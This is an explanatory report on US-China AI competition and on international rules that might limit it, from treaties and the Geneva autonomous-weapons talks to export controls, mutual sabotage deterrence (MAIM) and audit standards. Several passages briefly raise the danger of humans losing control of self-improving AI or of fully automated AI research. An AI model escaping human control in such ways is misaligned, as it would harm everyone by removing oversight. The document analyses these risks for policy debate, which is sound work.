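# International Standards to Prevent an AI Arms Race, and the Roles of Citizens, Firms and Government

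## What an AI arms race is, and what international standards are

An AI arms race is a competition in which each side speeds up its development or military use of artificial intelligence, mainly because it fears the other side's progress. The phrase usually refers to the United States and China. International standards are shared rules that might limit such a competition. The term can be used narrowly for technical specifications that a tester can check, or broadly for everything from statements of ethics to treaties.

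### Arms race, commercial rivalry and race to be first

Scholars have disputed the phrase "AI arms race" for years. Paul Scharre, an analyst of military technology, rejected it in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), using a test that the political scientist Michael Wallace proposed in 1979. Under this test, an arms race requires two or more countries of roughly comparable strength whose foreign and defence policies depend heavily on each other. Their rivalry must cause their military spending to grow abnormally fast at the same time. Military spending normally grows about 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, but in an arms race it grows more than 10 percent and can reach 20 or 25 percent. The standard examples are the naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War and the nuclear race between the United States and the Soviet Union.

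Military AI was far from meeting that test in 2020. Scharre cited an estimate of $5 billion for American defence research on AI, about 0.7 percent of a budget of more than $700 billion. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre put the share at roughly 1 percent and said that the real contest was over whose organisations could adopt the technology. These figures are becoming dated. Smith (2026), in *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones*, reported that the Pentagon would consider cutting expensive conventional weapons to protect its spending on cheap drones and autonomous systems if Congress did not approve $350 billion in defence funding. That is a real change of priorities, but the test for an arms race requires evidence from two countries.

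A spending test also fits AI badly, because AI is a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity than to a missile, and private companies make most of the investment in it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. It found that scholars tend to call the overall competition a "technology race", while accepting that it could contain an arms race in military applications. Defining the race by its motive, fear of the rival, avoids the problem of measuring spending, but motives are hard to prove. For example, a minister who doubles an AI budget may fear China, want economic growth, or both.

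Commercial rivalry has a different motive: companies speed up to win customers. *AI and Arms Races*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, therefore treats revenue and market share as the most reliable measures of success. Two firms can compete fiercely for years without making either firm's home country feel less safe.

A race to be first, such as the race to the Moon, is different because it needs a finish line and a prize for whoever crosses it. For AI, the finish line usually proposed is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A commentary published by the Lowy Institute describes this as a technology so powerful that its owner could dominate the world, for example by crippling a rival's military command through cyberattacks. *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, by the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), argues that no such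 line exists because knowledge about AI leaks too fast. OpenAI released o1, its first model to reason at length before answering, in September 2024 and said little about how it worked, but four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model of the same kind. Arbel and Tokson allow one possible exception, an AI that improves itself so quickly that a small lead compounds, though they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to limit this effect.

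### The security dilemma

In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes for its own safety make other states feel less safe, so they respond in kind. Robert Jervis's 1978 article *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* is the best-known statement of the idea. In the First World War, for example, Germany took up chemical weapons partly because it feared French work on poison gas. Soldiers on both sides then suffered from a new weapon that gave neither side a significant advantage.

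Making a rival less secure is not always a mistake, because it may deter an attack. Scharre takes this point from the political scientist Charles Glaser, who also pointed out that arming is sometimes rational even when the rival will arm in return. But if the rival matches every step, both countries will have spent money and either left the balance between them unchanged or made war more dangerous for everyone.

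This is a collective action problem, in which all parties would gain if all held back, but each has reason not to hold back alone. Within a country, a government can solve such a problem by imposing a rule on everyone. When high-speed trading programs began to cause sudden crashes in share prices, for example, financial regulators imposed "circuit breakers" that halt trading for everyone at once. No regulator has authority over both the United States and China, so any such rule has to come from the states themselves. Jervis used the prisoner's dilemma, a standard game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, to work out when states might cooperate. Cooperation is more likely when being cheated does little harm and cheating brings little gain, when mutual restraint brings large benefits and its absence does serious harm, and when each side expects the other to cooperate.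 Most proposals for international rules on AI are attempts to change one of these conditions.

### Three competitions under one name

The term "AI race" may refer to any of three contests, and a country can be heavily involved in one while barely taking part in another.

The military AI race is the contest to put AI into weapons, intelligence and command. Much of it is about speed. Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defence, once asked how America would respond if its competitors handed decisions to machines that were faster than people, even if the decisions were bad. If one side automates to save seconds, the other feels pressure to do the same. Chinese scholars have written of a battlefield "singularity", the point at which combat moves faster than human decisions, and American scholars call a similar scenario "hyperwar". Arbel and Tokson write that Russia and Ukraine both already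 deploy drones that can identify and destroy targets without explicit human permission.

Economic adoption is the contest to use AI throughout industry and public services. It gets less news coverage but may matter more in the long run. Scharre compares it to the industrial revolution. In 1790 China had roughly a third of the world's manufacturing output and Europe about a quarter. By 1900 Europe had 62 percent and China 6, and military power had shifted in the same direction. China's government appears to have learned from this. According to the German broadcaster DW, its "AI Plus" initiative aims to embed AI in manufacturing, health care and government, and the long-term plan is a "fully AI-powered" society by 2035. It is unclear who is ahead. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* cites a July 2024 survey in which 83 percent of Chinese organisations said they used generative AI,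 against 65 percent of American ones, along with other surveys that contradict it. Other criteria also give different answers.

The third contest is the pursuit of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. (Since September 2026 the White House has also used the word for AI in general.) A nearer milestone is artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which would match capable people at most such tasks. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, see three dangers in racing for either: a rival may win, the race may set off a war, or people may lose control of the AI. Earlier arms races carried the first two dangers, but the third is new and would harm the winner as much as the loser.

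It isn't obvious that both countries are running this third race. Kyle Chan writes in Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* that America is obsessed with reaching AGI and its companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, while Chinese firms compete on efficiency, adoption and putting AI into physical products. This difference limits what any one rule could do. A ban on weapons that fire without human approval would not slow the race to superintelligence, and a cap on the computing power that goes into the largest models would do little to stop a cheap drone from choosing its own target.

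### From principle to treaty

Five kinds of international rule matter here, and they differ in strength. One rule, "a human must decide on the use of force", can take the form of any of them. The table gives illustrative wordings.

| Kind of rule | What it is | The rule about force in that form |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical principle | A general statement of what AI should respect, without a test of compliance | "Decisions over life and death should remain in human hands." |
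| Norm | A shared expectation about how actors of a given kind should behave, written or unwritten | Armed forces expect one another to have an officer approve each strike, and criticise those that don't. |
| Technical standard | A detailed, agreed specification or procedure against which an inspector can check a product or organisation | The weapon stays locked until a trained operator has viewed the target and confirmed the attack. It records both steps, and testers try to make it fire without them. |
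| Soft law | Written international commitments that are not legally binding | Governments sign a declaration that a person will take every decision to use force, and promise to report each year on how they ensure it. |
| Treaty | A written agreement that binds the states that join it under international law | "No party shall use a weapon that attacks a target without a human decision." States ratify the text, and a breach is a breach of law. |

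The order reflects the level of political commitment, but more commitment does not always mean more precision. A treaty could require a "human decision" without specifying whether an operator with two seconds to press a button has made one. A technical standard can specify this exactly, but an army that has not adopted the standard may ignore it. A serious rule about the use of force would probably need both a treaty and a technical standard.

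States often go only part of the way towards an international standard. Several governments, for example, have given assurances that people will keep control of nuclear launches. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would honour such an assurance, and cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating the launch decision.

In November 2026 states came close to opening negotiations on rules for weapons that can kill without human control, but they agreed only to more talks. They met in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that already has five protocols on particular weapons. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed the negotiations. The 128 countries that have ratified the convention decide by consensus, so any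 one of them can block an agreement.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text weakened over a week of negotiations. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, and the tone is partisan. Early in the week a clear majority backed a plan to "negotiate" a legally binding "protocol" by 2028. By Friday night the protocol had become an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning the draft still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and by half past three they had been removed. The states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", which may end up as a treaty or as soft law. Russia and the United States can each veto a treaty.

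### Who takes part, and what is at stake at home

States sign treaties, command armies and write the laws that firms must obey. The United States and China matter most because they lead in AI, but the Geneva talks showed that Russia can block a weapons treaty and that middle-sized countries can put one on the agenda. AI firms such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek build the systems and understand them best, which gives them a large say in any technical standard. Citizens take part by voting and through civil society groups such as Stop Killer Robots and the Future of Life Institute. International bodies host negotiations, draft texts and sometimes set deadlines. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, set 2026 as the year to launch negotiations on autonomous weapons. Standards organisations, such as the International Organization for Standardization, work on specifications with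 less publicity.

The competition also puts pressure on democratic institutions. Elections depend on voters who can tell what is true, and advanced AI could spread deception widely. Legislatures and a free press need information, but Rendall and colleagues argue that racing encourages secrecy, which makes it harder to debate the risks in public. Lobbyists have already cited the race with China to argue for a ten-year halt to AI regulation by American states. Courts must be able to hold both firms and government agencies to the law.

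Civilian control of force, the principle that elected leaders command the military, is at risk. Scharre warns that if automated forces act faster than a president or prime minister can decide, leaders may be unable to limit or end a war. Rendall and colleagues observe that an American monopoly on superintelligence might give a would-be dictator in the United States the same tools that people fear the Chinese government would have.

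### Where things stand in late 2026

The American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make the strongest publicly available models, and China is close behind. The size of the American lead depends on the measure. CEPA lists military systems in use, research spending, manufacturing and business adoption as possible measures, and finds mixed results that point to an American lead. A gap between models can also close quickly, as it did when DeepSeek followed OpenAI's o1 within four months.

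No binding global rule limits how capable an AI system may become, or how far armies may let one control the use of force. The Geneva process runs until 2028, and the 2026 agreements between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping involve only the United States and China.

People who have thought hard about an AI arms race disagree on what to do. Some hold that the United States and its allies should stay ahead because their lead is their best protection. Others want shared ethical principles and technical standards, which firms and governments can adopt without waiting for a treaty. More cautious advocates of arms control want rivals to make limited agreements, beginning with military AI. Advocates of a binding treaty think only an enforceable limit on the most advanced systems will be enough. Within countries, some want citizens, firms and government to divide responsibility so that each can check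 the others. Critics of close partnership between government and AI firms answer that the two may protect each other from the public.

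## The case for staying ahead of rivals

Supporters of primacy want the United States and its allies to keep a clear lead over China in AI and to reject international rules that would slow them down. The Trump administration holds this view, as do some analysts who take the dangers of AI seriously. They argue that advanced AI may decide the balance of power, that rivals will not reliably keep promises about it, and that binding rules would therefore restrain only those who obey them. They also argue that a lead held by democracies would protect democratic institutions and buy time for safety work.

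### The argument

In the dramatic version of the premise about power, AI that improves itself turns a small lead into a decisive one. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a country with sole control of such AI could design weapons faster than anyone could counter them, and that its missile defences and cyberweapons might neutralise another country's nuclear deterrent. In a milder version, AI raises output and military strength over decades, as industrialisation did for Europe, and the countries that use it best become the most powerful.

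Artificial superintelligence (ASI) may not enable a country to disarm its rivals. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, by Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, sets out arguments on both sides. Delaney writes that even a superintelligence would struggle to disarm a nuclear power, because states can keep their nuclear command systems off outside networks, and an attack that missed a few dozen warheads would still invite retaliation. But the case for primacy doesn't depend on certainty, because few governments would choose to risk even a modest chance that second place means permanent subordination.

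The case against relying on promises comes mostly from history. *AI Dialogue with China*, from the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, describes two ways treaties fail. In 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit the tonnage of their battleships. The limits seemed to work for about a decade, but in 1934 Japan withdrew and began to build freely, after the other navies had spent years planning their fleets around the treaty. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and, without withdrawing, secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history.

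R Street expects limits on AI to be harder to verify than limits on battleships. An inspector can measure a battleship, but the number of parameters in a model (the adjustable values it learns in training) is a poor guide to what the model can do, and a research programme that obeys a treaty looks much like one that breaks it. If the United States limited its own firms, other countries could use the time to catch up.

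These precedents are weaker evidence than R Street suggests. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, so its failure mainly shows that unchecked promises are unreliable. The naval treaty did limit battleships for a decade, which is longer than the period most AI forecasts cover. The premise that rules restrain only those who follow them therefore depends on whether outsiders could detect cheating in AI, and how soon.

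One argument for democracies staying ahead is that courts, elections and a free press can't protect a country that a stronger authoritarian state is able to coerce. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, connected staying ahead to safety in *Situational Awareness*, a widely read series of essays from 2024. He argues that a lead of a year or two would let the United States slow down at the most dangerous moment and get safety right, while a lead of a month or two would force it to rush. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent is concerned with a more immediate threat. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he sees a technological lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which attackers already use to break into computer systems.

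This premise depends on the leading democracy staying democratic. As Rendall and colleagues warned, sole control of superintelligence could help a would-be dictator in Washington as easily as one in Beijing.

### From "sign nothing" to a Manhattan Project

Donald Trump put the administration's position to foreign leaders at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. According to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026), he called AI "almost completely good" but with "bad elements" that need careful management, then said that the United States opposes "any form of robust regulation or anything to control and stifle SI" (super intelligence, the White House's word for AI).

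Reports of that sentence differ on one adjective. The excerpts that White House reporters circulated have "robust", but *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026), from the Turkish state news agency Anadolu Ajansı, has "globalist". A president who opposes only "globalist" regulation could still accept strict rules at home. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) notes that the excerpts mention no new order, bill or rule.

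The administration keeps its distance from global rule-making in practice too. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, the United States took part only at working level when governments held an international dialogue on AI governance in the summer of 2026, after six months of consultations and more than 1,500 written submissions. But on the day of the Shenzhen speech, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Bessent said this agreement had nothing to do with the competition, which suggests that the administration objects more to limits on how fast AI advances than to limits on how armies use it.

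R Street advises Washington to talk with Beijing but not to sign any agreement. It wants the two governments to identify shared concerns and set up crisis channels like the Cold War hotline, which let Moscow and Washington communicate without limiting either side's weapons. Bessent's Treasury led the American side of the proposed dialogue, and R Street fears that finance officials would agree to binding commitments because these look like results at the end of a summit.

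The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made the most ambitious proposal. In November 2024 it recommended that Congress fund a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, to race to artificial general intelligence. Aschenbrenner also expected the government to take charge of the effort eventually. Both views go well beyond the position of the administration, which mostly wants private firms to win with little interference.

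### Chips, allies and exports

In a speech at the Hudson Institute, Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, said America must win on innovation, market share and supply chains. He accused America's opponents of using other countries' dependence on them as "a leash". The administration's main instruments follow from these three priorities.

Export controls aim to slow a rival's progress in AI. Training and running the most capable AI takes huge numbers of advanced chips, and American companies, above all Nvidia, design the best ones. The US government can therefore require a licence for each sale and refuse it for the most powerful chips. In November 2026 the most advanced chip that Chinese buyers could get with a licence was the H200, from Nvidia's second tier.

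A Chinese company can get around American chip controls by renting chips in someone else's data centre. On 16 November the Commerce Department moved to stop this with a rule that would require licences to send advanced American chips to data centres in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. An alleged spying scandal at Nvidia had already strengthened the position of members of Congress who want stricter controls.

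It is hard to tell how well the controls work. Bessent said Chinese firms had ordered few H200s because they were trying to build their own chips, and guessed that they were "probably many years behind". If he is right, the controls have given the United States more time. But they have also given China a strong reason to stop depending on American chips, and once it does, it can ignore the controls. Bloomberg Intelligence analysts cited in InternetUA's *Дев’ять країн підписали угоду про захист технологій ШІ від Китаю* (2026) think China could lead the world in large language models by 2030 despite the restrictions.

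Alliances are supposed to make the controls harder to evade and to protect the American side's supplies. The main one is Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in late 2025. In its founding text, the *Pax Silica Declaration*, members affirm in general terms that they need reliable supply chains and trustworthy AI. India was not in the initial group, as NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* noted, but membership grew quickly. The EU joined in June 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026).

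On 15 November 2026 a smaller group went further and signed the San Francisco Declaration. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) lists the signatories from the State Department's announcement: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. (The Financial Times counted nine, and InternetUA's summary of its report omits Singapore.) The governments agreed on a common way to identify two kinds of asset:

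- sensitive technologies, including materials, software and know-how, whose theft or transfer could give a hostile state a military or intelligence advantage;
- critical infrastructure, such as ports, power grids and communications networks, whose disruption would hurt the AI supply chain.

They also promised to enforce their national policies more strongly and proposed five working groups, on subjects from supply chains to the adoption of AI across the economy.

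Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, reports the usual complaints that the wider initiative is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and that it leaves out Canada and Mexico. Bean still rates it highly among the available groupings. China's response has been hostile. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, calls the group an "exclusive small circle" that is blockading the AI supply chain. This is an example of the security dilemma, since measures that the signatories regard as protection look like encirclement to Beijing.

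The remaining tool is to sell American AI abroad, so that other countries build on American chips and models rather than Chinese ones. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) reported that 35 countries signed a declaration on AI opportunity at the June summit. But it is difficult to sell AI widely while keeping tight controls on it. Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration as a trusted partner on 15 November, and one day later the Commerce Department put it on the list of five countries whose data centres would need licences.

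### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, accept that AI may decide the balance of power but reject a Manhattan Project for AI. (Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.) They think China and Russia would attack a US project before it let the United States dominate them, and that the United States would do the same to a Chinese or Russian project. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

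Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state threatens to sabotage a rival's AI project before it succeeds, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation after an attack. The threat can deter even if the rival would never learn who sabotaged it. Hendrycks and Khoja consider frontier AI an easy target at present because it depends on data centres that are too large and hot to hide underground easily, on fragile chip supply chains, and on companies with lax security. A state could begin with spying and covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres only as a last resort.

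Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to stabilise the competition, because a government that expects to lose its data centres partway through has less reason to start racing to superintelligence. To keep the threat from causing a war, Hendrycks and Khoja want rivals to discuss in advance which projects would provoke sabotage, to escalate in small steps, and to avoid heavily fortifying their AI projects. Delaney adds that putting data centres in remote places would allow sabotage with less loss of life. Inspections could eventually replace spying.

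Delaney splits the prediction into three steps and estimates the probability of each. The first is that China expects an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless (70 percent). The second is that, if so, China acts forcefully enough to delay American AI by at least six months (60 percent). The third is that the United States then backs down rather than risk a world war (60 percent). Multiplying these gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25 percent. The figures are guesses, but the exercise shows that a plausible prediction can be unlikely when it depends on several uncertain events.

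#### Detection

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that the standoff is stable only if each side can see and sabotage the other's projects. *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, adds that there must be a level of progress that outsiders can monitor and interrupt before AI becomes smarter than people. Abecassis also thinks that self-improving AI could pass through the dangerous stage in days or weeks.

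Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months or years, and that intelligence agencies need little encouragement to spy on rival AI projects. Delaney, however, argues that MAIM works only if AI progresses at a moderate pace, which neither government can choose. If progress is too fast, China notices too late, and if it is too slow, China can keep up and has no need to attack.

#### Thresholds

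A central objection in Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* is that the dangerous point in AI development, unlike a nuclear attack, is not clear. A country could add computing power a little at a time and never give its rival an obvious moment to act. A more exact threshold might not help. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), researchers pointed out that the more precisely a red line is defined, for example as a score on a particular test, the less closely it matches the danger it is meant to capture.

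Hendrycks and Khoja propose AI research with no human involvement as a red line. They also argue that deterrence can work without a precisely defined red line. American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without defining "sufficiently", and no rival has taken down the American power grid. The comparison is imperfect because everybody would notice a national blackout, while a company could move from AI-assisted to fully automated research without outsiders knowing.

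#### Escalation

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND fear that a state with poor intelligence would attack too early. They also doubt that the threat of attack would deter a determined rival, because it would lose its programme whether it gave up or was attacked, so it may as well try. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became very resistant to hackers and saboteurs, only missiles could threaten them, and the standoff would be dangerously unstable.

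Hendrycks and Khoja answer that fortifying a project costs money and slows it down, and that a rival that does it anyway reveals its intentions. They also argue that most of these dangers come from the race to superintelligence itself and would exist without MAIM. That is a good reply to people who prefer an unrestrained race, but it is less convincing to those who prefer a treaty. Hendrycks and Khoja think, however, that wary states would accept inspections only after deterrence had given them a reason to.

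### Does a lead buy safety?

Aschenbrenner's argument for keeping a lead works only if the leader uses it to improve safety. A country that is six months ahead can slow down for at most six months before its rival catches up, and it can do this only once. DeepSeek followed OpenAI's first reasoning model with its own within four months, which would have left time for very little safety research.

A national lead may also be useless to the leading firm. Suppose one American company is six months ahead of its best Chinese rival but only one month ahead of another American company. If it pauses for four months to fix a safety problem, the United States still leads China, but the company falls behind its American rival, so it has a strong commercial reason not to pause. The government could remove this reason by ordering both companies to slow down, but Trump says he opposes that kind of robust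 regulation.

Some signs suggest that leaders prefer to use a lead to get further ahead. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has written that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". The lax security that Hendrycks and Khoja describe is a more practical example. Better security would make it harder for China to steal the lead, but it would take time and effort away from the competition, and in 2025 most laboratories had not accepted that tradeoff.

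Supporters of primacy can fairly reply that only a leader has the option to slow down. But time for safety work can also come from a mutual slowdown, such as the one MAIM might force. Delaney suggests comparing racing with a joint slowdown by multiplying, for each, the chance of making superintelligence safe by the value of the future that follows. If racing gives a 50 percent chance and a joint slowdown gives 75 percent, the slowdown is better as long as a future shared with China is worth more than two-thirds of one led by the United States. These numbers are illustrative, and the risk that sabotage starts a nuclear war would count heavily against MAIM. Someone who thinks extra time adds little to safety, or that sharing power with Beijing would be terrible, will still prefer to race.

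A government that wanted to use a lead for safety could commit to that in advance, for example by passing a law that makes all its leading companies slow down together when their systems reach a dangerous level of ability. R Street's objection to treaties is weaker here, because the law would not depend on any promise from China. The United States would still be ahead afterward as long as the slowdown was shorter than its lead.

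## The case for shared ethical principles and technical standards

A law that slowed every American AI company would leave companies in other countries free to move quickly. Supporters of shared principles and standards want a similar effect across borders, through rules that any country can adopt and that firms can follow without waiting for a treaty. António Guterres and the governments of many European and middle-sized countries hold this view. In September 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic also asked the UN Security Council for common standards.

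### How common standards could slow a race

Much of the pressure to cut corners comes from uncertainty about what others will do. A laboratory that stops to test a model for dangerous abilities falls behind much less if it can expect its rivals to run the same tests. One of Jervis's conditions for cooperation is that each side expects the other to cooperate.

Common tests make that expectation more reasonable. Two companies can both call their models safe after measuring different things. If they run the same test in the same way, anyone can compare the results, and a government can learn how dangerous a foreign model is without seeing how its makers built it.

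Skipping a recognised test is embarrassing and may lose a company money. Suppose a company would earn an extra $100 million by releasing a model three months early without testing it. If hospitals and banks that would have spent $150 million on the model then refuse to buy it, the company loses more than it gains. But buyers can't insist on a test until they know which one to ask for.

Shared principles and standards work best on companies that sell openly and care about their reputation. They have much less effect on a military laboratory, or on a company that keeps its best model for its own use. A government that thinks second place means permanent subordination will also tolerate a lot of criticism. Common standards are therefore likely to do more to limit commercial rivalry than to ease the security dilemma. They would still be worth having, since private companies make most of the investment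 in AI.

### How a norm spreads

The best-known account of how shared expectations take hold is *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), by the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink. They divide the life of a norm into emergence, cascade and internalisation.

A norm begins with "norm entrepreneurs", people who try to persuade governments that some accepted practice is wrong. Henry Dunant, a Swiss businessman who saw thousands of wounded soldiers left without care after the Battle of Solferino in 1859, campaigned for armies to spare medics and the wounded, and the Red Cross gave the campaign a permanent organisation. Many such campaigns fail. Those that succeed reach a tipping point, rarely before about a third of the world's states have adopted the norm. Which states adopt it also matters, because the norm can't achieve its purpose without certain "critical"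 states.

After the tipping point, the norm cascades, as governments adopt it mainly because their peers have and because they want to look legitimate. For example, about 60 states supported a ban on anti-personnel landmines by May 1997, and more than 120 signed a treaty that December. In the final stage, the norm becomes a habit, maintained by laws, professional training and office routine. People stop arguing about it, just as most countries no longer debate whether women should vote.

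For AI, the first stage is well under way. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), 128 of the 194 statements in the UN General Assembly's September 2026 debate mentioned AI, up from five in 2022. But this attention doesn't yet amount to a norm, which has to specify a behaviour, for example that no company releases a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose systems of its time) until an outside laboratory has tested whether it helps people make biological weapons.

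A cascade would probably need about 65 governments to adopt a norm of that kind. It would also need the United States and China, because companies in those two countries develop almost all the leading general-purpose models (UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). The landmine ban protects civilians wherever its members have stopped laying mines, even though the United States, China and Russia never joined it. It is not an encouraging precedent for a testing norm, which would miss nearly all the leading models without the United States and China.

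Internalisation would mean that developers test for danger as routinely as structural engineers calculate loads, because their training, insurers and customer contracts all assume it. There are faint signs of this. At a July 2026 discussion summarised by Brookings, participants noted that Chinese AI law now contains the categories of misuse, malfunction and systemic risk from the international safety reports. China adopted these categories without a treaty, much as the theory would predict, but this is still far from adopting common practices.

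Time is a bigger problem, because a lead in AI can disappear within months. The campaign for women's suffrage took many decades, and the campaign against landmines took most of the 1990s.

### The main instruments

Governments have already written many principles for AI, and the table compares the main texts. The OECD is an organisation of mostly rich democracies, and the Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the European Union.

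| Instrument | Content | Who has joined | Legal force | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles (2019, revised 2024) | Well-being; human rights, democratic values and fairness; transparency; safety; accountability | 47 adherents at the 2024 revision, including the EU | None | Active |
| UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI (2021) | Values and detailed policy advice, including a rejection of social scoring and mass surveillance | All 193 states that were members in 2021 | None, though members report on progress | Active; the United States is due to leave UNESCO at the end of 2026 |
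| G7 Hiroshima code of conduct (2023) | Eleven actions for developers of advanced AI, such as testing, security and incident reports | The G7 wrote it, and companies volunteer | None | Active; updated reporting framework since May 2026 |
| Council of Europe convention on AI (2024) | Human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout the life of an AI system | 21 signatories, including the United States, Japan and the EU | Binding on parties once in force | One ratification; not in force |
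| AI summit declarations (2023 to 2026) | First catastrophic risk, later access and growth | 28 countries and the EU at Bletchley; dozens at later summits | None | Most recent in New Delhi, February 2026 |

The OECD principles have spread furthest beyond the countries that first adopted them. In June 2019, G20 leaders, including those of China and Russia, endorsed principles drawn from the OECD's. More countries have adopted UNESCO's text, which is also more detailed. It shows how much governments will agree to when no court can enforce their commitments.

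The Hiroshima code is for companies: developers answer a common questionnaire, and the OECD publishes the answers. The system relies almost entirely on companies' concern for their reputations, so it needs people who will read the answers and complain about bad ones. The G7's leaders have not helped much. Brookings notes that their texts from the June 2026 summit at Évian, a month after the update, left out the process, even though France had invited the heads of several AI companies to lunch with them.

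Only the Council of Europe's convention would create legal obligations. In October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories but only one ratification, by the EU on 15 May (Council of Europe, 2026). A Council of Europe leaflet counts all the G7 members among the signatories, though France, Germany and Italy are included only through the EU. According to the Council of Europe, the convention enters into force at least three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe members. The EU isn't a member of the Council, so the convention needs four more ratifications, three of them from its member countries.

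Even in force, the convention would do little about an arms race. Parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, and it excludes national defence altogether. Parties can also choose whether to apply its principles to private companies. Norway has declared that it will, and the EU will do so through its AI Act, but Ukraine has promised only "other appropriate measures".

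The international AI summits began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, where the United States and China both signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. The key word in the summit's title changed from "Safety" at Bletchley to "Action" in Paris in 2025 and "Impact" in New Delhi in 2026, and the later declarations gave more space to access and economic growth. The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris declaration. The United States and China both endorsed the New Delhi declaration, but it contained only voluntary measures.

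The summits' most useful product may be a report that the countries at Bletchley commissioned. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl), and 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated an adviser.

### From a principle to an audit

Under the OECD's principle of accountability, the organisations that build or run an AI system should answer for whether it works properly. That principle is too general to check a company against. ISO/IEC 42001, a standard published in December 2023, breaks it down into things an auditor can look for. The standard covers how an organisation manages its AI and does not set a threshold that models must meet.

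A joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) wrote the standard. National standards bodies send experts, many of whom work for technology companies, and each participating country has one vote. A draft passes if two-thirds of the participating members support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. American and Chinese experts therefore work on the same text, and neither country can veto it, as either can at the weapons talks in Geneva.

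Suppose a bank uses AI to screen loan applications. To meet the standard, its managers must decide who is responsible for the system, assess how it could harm applicants, keep records of how it performs and give staff a way to report concerns. An auditor from an independent certification firm reads the bank's documents, then interviews staff and samples the records. If the person responsible has never seen an error report, the auditor notes a failure, which the bank must correct. The certificate normally lasts three years, with annual checks. ISO does not issue certificates, and national accreditation bodies supervise the firms that do.

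The standard is voluntary, but buyers and trade rules can put pressure on suppliers and governments to follow it. A hospital or ministry can refuse to buy from uncertified suppliers. Under the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade, members must base their technical regulations on international standards, unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate. A government that adopts an incompatible rule may have to defend it in a trade dispute.

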